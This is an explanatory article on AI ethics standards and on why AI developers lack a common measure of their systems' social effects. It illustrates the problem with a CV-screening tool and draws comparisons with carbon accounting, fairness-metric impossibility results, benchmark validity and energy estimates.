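# Ethics standards for AI developers and the missing common measure of their systems' effects

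## What an ethics standard is and what AI developers lack

An ethics standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published statement of how people should build or use AI systems without wronging the people those systems affect. Companies, governments, professional associations and campaign groups have issued hundreds of these standards, most since 2016. Their force varies widely, from a page of values on a company's website to a technical specification that a law refers to. Nearly all commit their authors to values such as fairness, transparency or privacy, but few state which effects on people a company must look for, how it should measure them, how much harm is too much, or who outside the company will check.

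Without a common measure, two firms can each promise fairness and report that their system passed a fairness test, even though they tested different things on different people against different limits. Someone choosing between the two systems learns very little from their reports.

### A tool that screens CVs

A tool that sorts job applications, for example, can involve three firms. The first trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and supports many products. The second, a software vendor, adds instructions, a scoring scheme and a screen for recruiters, and sells the result as a CV-screening tool. The third, an employer, buys the tool, receives 2,000 applications for 20 posts, and uses the tool to pick the 100 that a recruiter will read. The first two firms are both developers, because one develops the model and the other develops the system. The employer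 is the deployer, because it uses the system on people. The applicants have no contract with the vendor and may not know that the tool exists.

The hiring tool might mark down older applicants or people with a gap in their employment, or infer an illness from that gap. If many employers in one trade buy the same tool, one quirk in the scoring could shut the same person out of all of them. It is hard to find out whether any of this happens because each firm holds only part of the evidence. The model's maker knows what went into training but has never seen the vacancy. The vendor knows the scoring scheme but usually not who got the job, and the employer knows who got the job but cannot inspect the model.

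### The instruments and their force

Eight instruments come up repeatedly in arguments about such a tool, and people often use the name of one for another.

| Instrument | What it is | Who issues it or carries it out | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A stated value, such as fairness, with no test of whether anyone has met it | Companies, governments, non-profits, international bodies | Bad publicity at most |
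| Code of ethics | A document on how a company's staff or a profession's members should act | Employers and professional associations | Discipline at work, or loss of membership |
| Technical standard | A specification that a standards body has adopted | International, European and national standards bodies | Nothing, unless a law or contract makes it binding |
| Evaluation | A systematic test of how a model or system behaves | Developers, academics, government institutes | Nothing, unless some rule ties a decision to the result |
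| Impact assessment | A documented process to identify who a system may affect, how badly, and what the company will do about it | Usually the developer or deployer | Depends on whether a law or a customer demands one |
| Audit | An examination against stated criteria by someone who did not build the system | Outside firms, researchers, regulators | A bad finding has only the force that a law, a contract or publicity gives it |
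| Certification | A formal statement by an outside body that an audited company or product meets a named standard | Certification bodies | Loss of the certificate, and of customers who insist on it |
| Law | A binding rule, such as the EU's AI Act | Legislatures and regulators | Fines, orders, damages |

The people who write standards use the word for something voluntary, though in ordinary English a standard is something one has to meet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standards body "with which compliance is not compulsory". A customer may still make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. The European Commission may also request a "harmonised" standard to accompany a law, and a firm that follows that standard is then presumed to comply with the law.

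Audits and certificates need a standard, or something like one, to exist first. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for the testing trade, defines an audit as a check against requirements fixed beforehand. Certification is a third party's statement that a product or company meets the requirements. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. When the company makes the statement itself, it is called a "declaration". If the CV tool's vendor hires a consultant to examine the tool but keeps control of the work, the examination is still first-party. An employer that tests the tool before buying it is a second party. According to ISO's website, outside bodies do the certifying, and no company can truthfully claim to hold a certificate from ISO.

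An auditor who arrives at the vendor's office with only the word "fair" to go on has nothing to audit against.

### The four parts of a common measure

That auditor would need a common measure, which consists of an agreed list of effects, a method for measuring them, a threshold, and someone independent to check.

Company accounts have all four. Accounting rules specify what a firm must report and how to value it. The threshold is materiality, meaning roughly that an error matters if it is large enough to change a reader's decision. An outside auditor signs off on the accounts. Fraud still happens, but people who disagree about a company's profit are at least arguing about the same measure.

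Greenhouse-gas reporting is younger and makes a closer comparison, since it began as a voluntary attempt to count a harm that falls on outsiders. Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of accounting rules. The list of effects is a short list of gases, and the rules convert each into one unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The basic method is multiplication:

emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity

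Suppose a firm uses 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in a year, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and has contracts for enough wind power to cover all of it. Its emissions from electricity, which the GHG Protocol calls Scope 2, can be calculated in two ways. According to the sustainability publication Trellis, a "location-based" total reflects the grids where a company operates, while a "market-based" total allows deductions for its renewable-energy contracts. The firm's location-based total is 4,000 tonnes, and its market-based total is zero. Companies have to report both, and still would under the changes proposed in GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*.

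So one firm has two correct answers for the same year that differ by 4,000 tonnes, and people dispute the difference. At present a company can set solar power from a June afternoon against electricity it used on a January night. A technical working group of the GHG Protocol recommended that companies match the two hour by hour, and the Protocol's standards board approved the proposal for public consultation. GHG Protocol (2026), which summarised the responses in July, found low support for hourly matching. A second consultation was due later in the year, with the new standard expected in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). A scientist also resigned from the World Resources Institute, one of the organisations behind the Protocol, amid a disagreement over how to count forest carbon, which Bloomberg News covered in *Dispute over counting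 forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026). Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard*, describes a debate over how to measure emissions and who is responsible for each ton.

The third and fourth parts are weaker here than in company accounts. The Protocol produces a count but sets no limit, so any limit has to come from a law or the company's own target. Whether an outsider checks the count depends largely on where the company operates.

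Even so, AI has much less than this. Because they share a common measure, even an incomplete and bitterly contested one, the opponents in the hourly-matching dispute can compute both figures for the same company and see exactly how far apart they are.

In London Business School's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom*, Ioannis Ioannou, who teaches strategy, argues that investors and regulators have a shared language for a firm's effects on the environment but almost nothing equivalent for the social effects of its technology. Ioannou gives reasons why such a language is harder to develop for social effects. Emissions are purely bad, so the aim is to cut them, whereas the same AI system may do great good and serious damage. Responsibility for the damage is spread across the toolmaker, the firm that deploys the tool and that firm's clients. The damage also builds slowly and is mixed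 up with other changes in the economy.

The CV tool fits this description. It may save recruiters weeks of reading but also cause them to miss good candidates, and three firms share the blame. But the contrast with carbon is overstated, because responsibility for a tonne of emissions is also disputed, as the Scope 2 argument shows. Accountants dealt with that dispute by writing two conventions and requiring both. Ioannou's argument doesn't rule out doing the same for AI.

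### How principles multiplied

AI developers do have something that resembles the first part, a list. It is a list of values.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47 and sustainability in 14.

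The same study found that the documents used the same words to mean different things, which is good reason to doubt that those counts are a sign of consensus, as many people have taken them to be. In some documents, "transparency" meant that companies should disclose source code. In others, it meant disclosing how they use data, the limits of the system or who is responsible for it. "Fairness" meant the removal of bias in some and a right to appeal in others. The proposed remedies also varied with who wrote the document. Audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, and technical fixes came mostly from companies.

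Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that people drafting ethics principles for AI can agree only on very abstract ones, because the principles must cover settings as different as courts, hospitals, banks and shops. They settle on words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which philosophers call essentially contested concepts because reasonable people hold conflicting views of what they mean, based on deeper political commitments. Each view leads to different requirements for an actual system, but the conflict stays hidden until someone tries to build one. The developer then has to choose a meaning alone, and the agreement on the word gives that choice no authority.

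People can sign the same statement of principles and still disagree about whether the CV tool is fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the stated requirements. If the tool shortlists exactly those 100 people, the vendor can call it fair because it treats equally qualified applicants alike. But it also shortlists men at one and a half times the rate of women, so anyone who takes fairness to mean equal rates will call it unfair. To shortlist 50 of each, the vendor would have to drop 10 qualified men and add 10 unqualified women, which would violate the vendor's definition of fairness. A third person might object to the requirements themselves, such as unbroken employment.

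Mittelstadt concedes that vagueness is useful because it lets people adapt a principle to its setting. Medicine's principles are just as abstract, but ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of decided cases turn them into rules that a doctor can follow or break. In Mittelstadt's account, AI development lacks these, and even the codes of ethics from the two large computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical by comparison. This seems to explain why principles alone do so little, but the medical comparison suggests that people can make them specific, given institutions and time.

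AI ethics guidelines kept appearing, and the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* from AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaign group, reached 167 entries. A more recent count, *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), sorts 54 declarations into three tiers by what backs them. National governments and international bodies such as the OECD issued these declarations from 2017 to 2025. Most are in the lowest tier, where declarations have no accompanying law, oversight body or duty to report. The article calls these "toothless". The middle tier adds procedures, such as an assessment tool, that nobody enforces. In the top tier, a law backs the principles with penalties.

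That finding is plausible, but the article should be read with caution. It gives no count for each tier, one person did all the coding, and the appendix lists 33 national texts where the article reports 45. Its headline figure, "universal adoption" of principles such as privacy, means only that a principle was common in each of four regions; half of the European declarations omit privacy. The article also claims, without citing a source, that a UNESCO assessment tool cut complaints of algorithmic discrimination in Germany's public sector by 32%.

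Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, thinks the large number of ethics declarations does damage, because each urgent declaration without enforcement makes the next easier to ignore. The best reply is that some non-binding rules become binding. *Ethics Without Teeth?* points out that the OECD and UNESCO principles contributed to European law. But that took political agreement, existing assessment methods and authorities with the power to punish, and most declarations have none of these.

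### Which of the four parts AI has

AI developers list values, such as "fairness", without specifying what to measure. A vendor committed to fairness must still decide whether to count rejections by sex, age, disability or all three. Developers run many evaluations, but each largely chooses its own methods, and agreed thresholds are rare. London Business School cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 80% of organisations would have formal AI policies by 2026, but Ioannou notes that most of these are internal guidelines that no outsider verifies.

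A tool used by Canada's federal government comes closer than most to an ethics standard. Officials answer 51 questions about a planned system's risks and 34 about how they will reduce them. The answers produce a score that sets the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards it needs, such as peer review or human oversight. The tool thus combines a list, a method and a threshold. But the score reflects what officials expect before the system runs, so a department that is too optimistic will score its system too low. The tool also doesn't bind private employers that use CV-screening software.

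In December 2026 AI developers have many principles and evaluations, as well as guidance from ISO (2025) on assessing a system's impact on individuals, groups and society. Binding laws, of which the EU's AI Act is the best known, cover some uses in some places. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that provides for independent audits, but that no enforcement mechanism was announced. Companies' published information about effects on people is still patchy. AI has no unit as widely accepted as the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent is in emissions reporting, and auditors have no shared criteria. An employer choosing between two CV-screening tools can ask each vendor for a fairness figure and will probably get one, but outside the few places where a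 law fixes the calculation, the employer has no assurance that the two figures measure the same thing.

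## Choosing which effects to count and how to measure them

A common measure starts with a list of effects. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, point out that no official standard exists for which effects of generative AI to evaluate or how to evaluate them, and offer a guide that moves towards one. Thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government sorted the possible effects in one workshop and discussed which were feasible to test in another. Researchers then spent a year collecting the existing tests.

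### Effects of a model and effects of its use

Their framework divides effects by whether a tester needs to know what the system is for. Seven categories apply to a base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven to survey what developers report, and the general examples below mostly follow those in that paper.

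| Category | What a tester can examine | An example for the model inside a CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Harmful associations with particular groups | Whether it links women's names with junior jobs |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, culturally offensive material | Whether it treats membership of a religious charity as suspect |
| Disparate performance | Systematically worse results for some groups | Whether it misreads CVs by people writing in a second language |
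| Privacy and data protection | Memorised or leaked personal data | Whether it can repeat details from CVs in its training data |
| Environmental costs | Electricity, carbon emissions, hardware | The energy it uses to score one CV |
| Financial costs | The cost of training and running the model | The price of scoring 2,000 CVs |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay and conditions of the people who label data and review content | What those workers earned |

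Solaiman and colleagues list five more categories that depend on use: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. In hiring, these would cover effects that testing the model alone could not reveal, such as recruiters who stop reading CVs and trust the score, or a vendor whose scoring scheme becomes the hiring policy of several hundred firms.

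Bias is hard to assign to either of the two levels. Whether an association does harm depends on what people use the model for, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that tests without a context give only narrow insight. They still think such tests are worth running because some patterns are unacceptable in any use. For example, if a model scores otherwise identical CVs lower when the name sounds African, its developer can see a problem without knowing who the customers are.

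### The severe risks that developers test for

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, focus much of their safety testing on help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. These risks overlap little with the seven categories. When Reuel and colleagues collected evaluations of social impact, they looked at reports that developers had produced with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, three bodies that test advanced models. They excluded these reports because the evaluations dealt with other domains, such as biosecurity.

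Developers have good reasons to test for severe risks. A single catastrophe could kill a great many people, and developers can check a model for any dangerous ability before release. The damage from a hiring tool is different because each wrong rejection is small and goes unnoticed, and the pattern appears only when someone adds up thousands of them. Neither kind of testing can replace the other. A vendor could truthfully tell an employer that its model had passed every test for severe risks without telling the employer anything about who gets an interview.

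Suppose three assessors examine the same CV-screening tool. The first works from the list of severe risks, confirms that the underlying model refuses to help with a cyberattack, and passes the tool. The second works through the seven base categories, finds that the model uses little electricity and scores matched CVs equally under men's and women's names, and also passes it. The third starts from people and society, gathers results from 30 employers in one trade, and finds that the tool has rejected the same 50 people at all of them because each has a two-year gap in employment. None of the assessors made a mistake, but only the third found the harm because only the third's list included it.

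The model's developer could not have found it either. Evaluating a finished application requires knowledge of its setting, and Reuel and colleagues note that the developers of base models often lack it. Some effects appear only when many people use a system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, puts these in a separate layer called systemic impact, which covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. The exclusion of the 50 applicants belongs in that layer. Each employer sees only one rejection per person. A vendor with access to all 30 employers' results could spot the pattern, but only if its contracts let it pool them.

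A longer list of effects isn't necessarily better, though. "Concentration of authority" is a real effect, but it's hard to say what a tester should count. Reuel and colleagues found no widely accepted taxonomy of social impacts. They didn't use several existing ones because some were too detailed to apply, and others treated social impact as a single item or covered only a model's behaviour. Carbon accountants had an easier start because they could list the gases. A usable list for AI probably has to state which firm holds the evidence for each effect.

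### From a value to a score

Once an effect is on the list, someone has to turn it into a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept like "reasoning" or "stereotype" to a set of test questions. They recommend the slower process that social scientists use to measure things like democracy or ideology, which they adapt from a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The table applies this process to their example, text that demeans social groups, and to the CV tool.

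| Step | Demeaning text | Fairness in the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Value | People should not face text that demeans them | Hiring should be fair |
| Definition | Text with dehumanising or offensive associations about women, people over 40 or disabled people | Qualified men and qualified women should have the same chance of reaching the shortlist |
| Indicator | The number of times a text uses certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases | The share of qualified men and of qualified women on the shortlist |
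| Test | Trained annotators count the patterns in a sample of the system's output | Two recruiters judge who is qualified in a sample of past applications, and the vendor runs the tool on the same sample |
| Score | The total count | 80% of qualified men, 80% of qualified women |

At each step, someone decides what to leave out. Wallach and colleagues' definition covers three groups and leaves out all others. The annotators could be linguists, members of the groups concerned or low-paid online workers, who will not all mark the same sentences. In the CV example, the definition doesn't cover how the tool treats applicants of different ages, and the test depends entirely on what the two recruiters think "qualified" means. A reader who sees "80%" in the vendor's brochure can't see any of these decisions.

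Writing the definition down separately helps because a disabled applicant can certainly object to a definition, but probably can't say much about a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues describe a case from their own experience in industry where the list of demeaning patterns had left out calling disabled people "inspirational".

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists and education researchers developed the idea for traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it into the debate about unfair algorithms and argued that many well-known harms came from a mismatch between a concept and what was measured in its place.

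Their clearest case comes from American healthcare, where hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need, but need is hard to measure, so many of the models predicted each patient's future costs instead. Patients who have trouble getting care run up lower bills than equally sick patients who get it easily, and in the United States Black patients are more likely to have that trouble. Only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black, and Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same predicted costs. The model was therefore a poor measure of need, even though it may have predicted costs very well.

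A CV tool can fail in the same way. If its developer trains it to predict whom recruiters hired in the past and calls that "suitability", any prejudice in those decisions becomes part of the definition. Testing the tool against the same decisions will then show high accuracy, even if they were prejudiced.

Jacobs and Wallach treat reliability as a separate requirement. A reliable measurement gives the same result if nothing has changed. They cite a statistical model of teaching quality that gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An employer can do a rough version of this check in an afternoon by submitting the same CV to the tool several times and comparing the scores.

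Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach say it is always a matter of degree. They describe seven kinds of evidence for it. For a new test of bias in hiring, an assessor might ask whether it covers the forms of bias that matter to applicants (content validity), whether its results agree with those of other sound tests of bias (convergent validity), and whether they are uncorrelated with measures of unrelated things such as reading ability (discriminant validity). Another kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people act on the scores. Wallach and colleagues point out that if a firm used a score for demeaning text to suppress such text, it might censor disabled people who had asked for help writing about their own lives.

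### What reviews of existing tests have found

Most published tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 of them for construct validity. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, kept 445 and answered questions about how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

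About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were disputed, as with "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results, so readers usually can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

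These figures have limitations. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and reviewers could easily differ on whether a definition is "contested". Most of the benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning and coding, and 8% test alignment. The finding about statistical tests is more reliable because a reviewer can simply look for them.

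Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them. They dropped eight that gave unusable or uninformative rankings and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. Benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning mostly agreed. Benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often did not, and some pairs had correlations around or below zero. An employer who chose the least biased model on one benchmark might therefore be choosing one of the most biased on another.

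The BBQ benchmark tests models for bias using questions about ambiguous situations. For example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just be bad at noticing that the text doesn't say. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their performance on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their performance on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a commercial model. A developer could probably raise it by improving the model's reasoning, without reducing its prejudice.

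Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another language model, ranked models more similarly than benchmarks on the same subject did. Within the bias benchmarks, a benchmark's results for gender were more similar to its own results for race than to another benchmark's results for gender.

Desai and colleagues suggest that "bias" may be several different things that need not rise and fall together, so they do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. That seems right, and it is a reason to report what a test measured, such as "chose a stereotyped answer in 4% of ambiguous questions", instead of the general label.

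In the DecodingTrust-Fair benchmark, models use details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They score worse the more their predictions differ between groups, so a model that reflects real inequality in earnings more accurately may look less fair. Whether it is less fair depends on the definition of fairness, which better test questions would not settle.

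### One tool and several measures of fairness

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and 60 from A and 30 from B are qualified. A CV-screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and on the shortlist | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and on the shortlist | 4 | 7 |
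| Total on the shortlist, out of 100 | 52 | 31 |
| Share of qualified applicants found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants wrongly picked | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 92% | 77% |

Three accurate claims about the same 200 people can support different judgments of the tool. The vendor can say that it is fair because it makes errors at the same rate in both groups. A campaigner can answer that Bs reach the shortlist at only 60% of the rate of As, a figure known as the impact ratio in New York City's rules on hiring tools. The recruiter may object that nearly a quarter of the Bs on the shortlist are unqualified, compared with one in thirteen of the As.

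Could the vendor fix the tool so that everyone is satisfied? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short formula why this is usually impossible. In words suited to hiring, it links four quantities within a group:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of applicants who are qualified
- *r*, the reliability of the shortlist: the share of people on it who are qualified
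- *m*, the miss rate: the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects
- *w*, the wrong-pick rate: the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists

The formula is:

w = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

The wrong-pick rate follows from counting applicants. In a group of *N* people, the tool shortlists (1 − m) × p × N qualified applicants, and for each of them it also shortlists (1 − r)/r unqualified ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong picks, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N unqualified applicants gives the rate. This is 1.5 × 4/48 × 0.8, or 10%, for group A and 0.43 × 7/24 × 0.8, also 10%, for group B.

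The vendor can't control *p*, which describes the applicants. If two groups have different base rates, giving them the same reliability and the same miss rate means their wrong-pick rates must differ. To bring group B's shortlist up to 92% qualified while still finding 24 of its 30 qualified people, the tool could wrongly pick only 2 of the 70 unqualified Bs, a rate of 3%, against 10% for As. The number of Bs on the shortlist would also fall from 31 to 26, which would strengthen the campaigner's complaint. Equal selection rates would make group B's shortlist less reliable, because a shortlist with 52 Bs would include at least 22 unqualified people.

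The formula grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both were right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and because of that difference, a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

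Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for systems that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance in each group. People who turn out to have the predicted property should get the same average score in each group, and the same should hold for people who turn out not to have it. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the property is equally common in each group. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the CV tool with a panel of recruiters who score candidates themselves would not remove the conflict.

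Chouldechova's version, which deals with yes-or-no decisions, allows a slightly different exception. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that a system can have both equal reliability and equal error rates if it never makes a false positive, which in hiring means never shortlisting an unqualified person. A tool that picked exactly 48 qualified As and 24 qualified Bs would meet both conditions, although it would still choose twice as many As.

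Measuring fairness can still be useful despite these theorems, which concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate version allows the three conditions to nearly hold when base rates are close. If 55 of the Bs were qualified, 91% of the Bs the same tool shortlisted would be qualified, against 92% of the As, and most people would call that equal. The tool would pass a common measure with a tolerance of, say, five percentage points. Base rates also depend on how the employer defines "qualified". If the employer counts only people with unbroken employment, and more Bs have taken time off to raise children, then this rule has produced some of the gap between 60 and 30.

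Because base rates vary between employers, a vendor also can't give a tool one fairness figure that applies everywhere. With the same error rates, this tool would give equal selection rates and equally reliable shortlists at an employer whose two groups of applicants were equally qualified, but very unequal ones at the employer in the table.

### Energy, where everyone agrees on the unit

Estimates of electricity use depend on the method, even though having an agreed unit, the watt-hour (Wh), should make electricity much easier to measure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) reports that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini assistant used 0.10 Wh by the method closest to earlier studies and 0.24 Wh by Google's preferred method.

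The difference comes mainly from the measurement boundary, which determines what equipment is counted. The narrow figure includes only the specialised AI chips while they are working. The wide figure adds 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 Wh for machines kept idle in case demand surges, and 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overheads, which together account for 0.10 Wh of the difference. The other 0.04 Wh arises because Google based the narrow figure on only the most efficient tenth of its data centres, to imitate the busy machines of a laboratory benchmark. The chips used 0.10 Wh there, compared with 0.14 Wh across the whole fleet.

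Even the wide boundary leaves out model training, networks outside Google's control and the user's device. Google's figure for water, 0.26 millilitres or about five drops, covers cooling at its data centres. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the true amount is far higher if one counts the water that power plants use. The carbon figure depends on whether one deducts for clean-energy contracts, a choice that divides greenhouse-gas accountants. Google's emissions for 2024 were 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after these deductions and 345 grams before them. One prompt uses 0.24 Wh, so its electricity causes 0.02 grams of emissions by the market-based method, which Google used and which includes the deductions, or 0.08 grams by the location-based method.

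More recent energy estimates differ because of the models they describe as well as the boundary they use. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. Of the 132 with a usable value, 127 counted the AI chips but only one fully counted idle machines. After Bahi adjusted the estimates to a common boundary, those for a short chat answer still ranged a hundredfold, from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, because they described models of very different sizes and ages. Estimates for similar models varied less. Five estimates for the standard version of a large commercial chatbot fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, within a factor of 1.8.

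So a useful figure has to specify the task as well as the boundary. Bahi's central estimates are 0.34 Wh for a short answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer from a model that reasons at length first, and 150 Wh for one job given to a coding agent. The last estimate is uncertain because it rests on one analyst's logs, and it has a range of 60 to 290 Wh. But even the low end is more than 170 times the figure for a short answer, so an assessor who applied Google's 2025 median to a company that uses many coding agents would get a figure that is far too low.

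The choice between a rate and a total matters just as much, because someone choosing between two chatbots needs the energy used per prompt, while someone planning a power grid needs the total. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Over roughly the same period, Google's total electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Joshi's *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026). Both can be true because people can send many more prompts and use AI for heavier tasks. Joshi, a critic of the industry, blames generative AI for the rise. It probably accounts for a large part, but the total covers everything Google runs.

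### Which disagreements better methods could end

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure an agreed idea of fairness from disagreements about which idea to adopt. Better methods can settle the first kind. The second kind is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach object to arguing about values in mathematical terms, because the people a system affects then can't see that anyone made a choice. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the parties would still disagree if they had perfect data.

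| Disagreement | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Does BBQ accuracy measure prejudice or reasoning? | Experiments such as Desai and colleagues' |
| Does the CV tool really find 80% of qualified Bs? | A larger sample |
| Does a Gemini prompt use 0.10 or 0.24 Wh? | A stated boundary, sample and task |
| Should the tool have equal error rates or equal selection rates? | A decision about values |
| How large a gap between groups is acceptable? | A decision about values, informed by what a smaller gap would cost |
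| Should a career break count against an applicant? | Evidence on whether it predicts poor work, and then possibly a decision about values |

The vendor's 80% for group B is based on 24 people out of 30. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 91%, so "equal error rates" may just mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. Testing a few hundred qualified applicants from each group would largely settle whether the rates differ.

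Career breaks are harder because they mix the two kinds of disagreement. If the employer's records show that people with a gap do the job equally well, the requirement is a bad measure of being qualified, and that should settle the argument. If they do slightly worse in their first months, someone still has to decide whether that justifies turning away people who have cared for a sick parent.

Different parties also have different stakes in the choice of a fairness measure. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that reliability tends to matter more to whoever makes the decision, and equal error rates more to applicants. For the CV tool, the recruiter wants to know how far to trust the shortlist, while a qualified B wants the same chance as a qualified A. Chouldechova observes that equal selection rates suit employment in particular, where a law may require them or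 an employer may want them. A vendor that picks the measure alone is taking a side, knowingly or not. Legislators and standards bodies have a better claim to decide, and both have begun to do so, through New York's rule and a draft European standard on bias.

They could also make a common measure without deciding which idea of fairness is correct. Vendors can report every measure even though the impossibility results rule out equalising them all. Each percentage in the hiring table comes from four counts per group: qualified people shortlisted, qualified people rejected, unqualified people shortlisted and unqualified people rejected. If every vendor published those counts for an agreed kind of vacancy, the campaigner and the recruiter could each work out the figure they care about, much as a reader of a company's carbon accounts can look at both Scope 2 totals.

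The counts are hard to get because an employer learns almost nothing about the applicants it rejects, so it doesn't know how many of them were qualified. To find out, recruiters would have to assess a random sample of the rejected CVs against a written definition of "qualified", without seeing the tool's score. That costs money and reintroduces the recruiters' own prejudices. An employer can calculate selection rates without this work, using its records of who applied, who reached the shortlist and which group each person belongs to.

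## Carrying out an impact assessment

An organisation has to act on figures like these when it carries out an impact assessment. The employer with 2,000 applicants for 20 posts could do one before buying the CV tool. It could choose from at least six published methods: an international standard, a Canadian government questionnaire, an article of EU law, and guidance from the Council of Europe, UNESCO and Microsoft. None is specific to hiring. An employer in the EU may also need a separate data protection impact assessment. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) explains that EU privacy law requires one when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk.

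### Describing the system and its use

The assessor begins by writing down what the tool does, who will use it and on whom. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a form for the company's own teams, has them answer the core questions again for each intended use, meaning each combination of user, task and place. A team would give separate answers for shortlisting warehouse staff and ranking managers for promotion, even if the software were the same.

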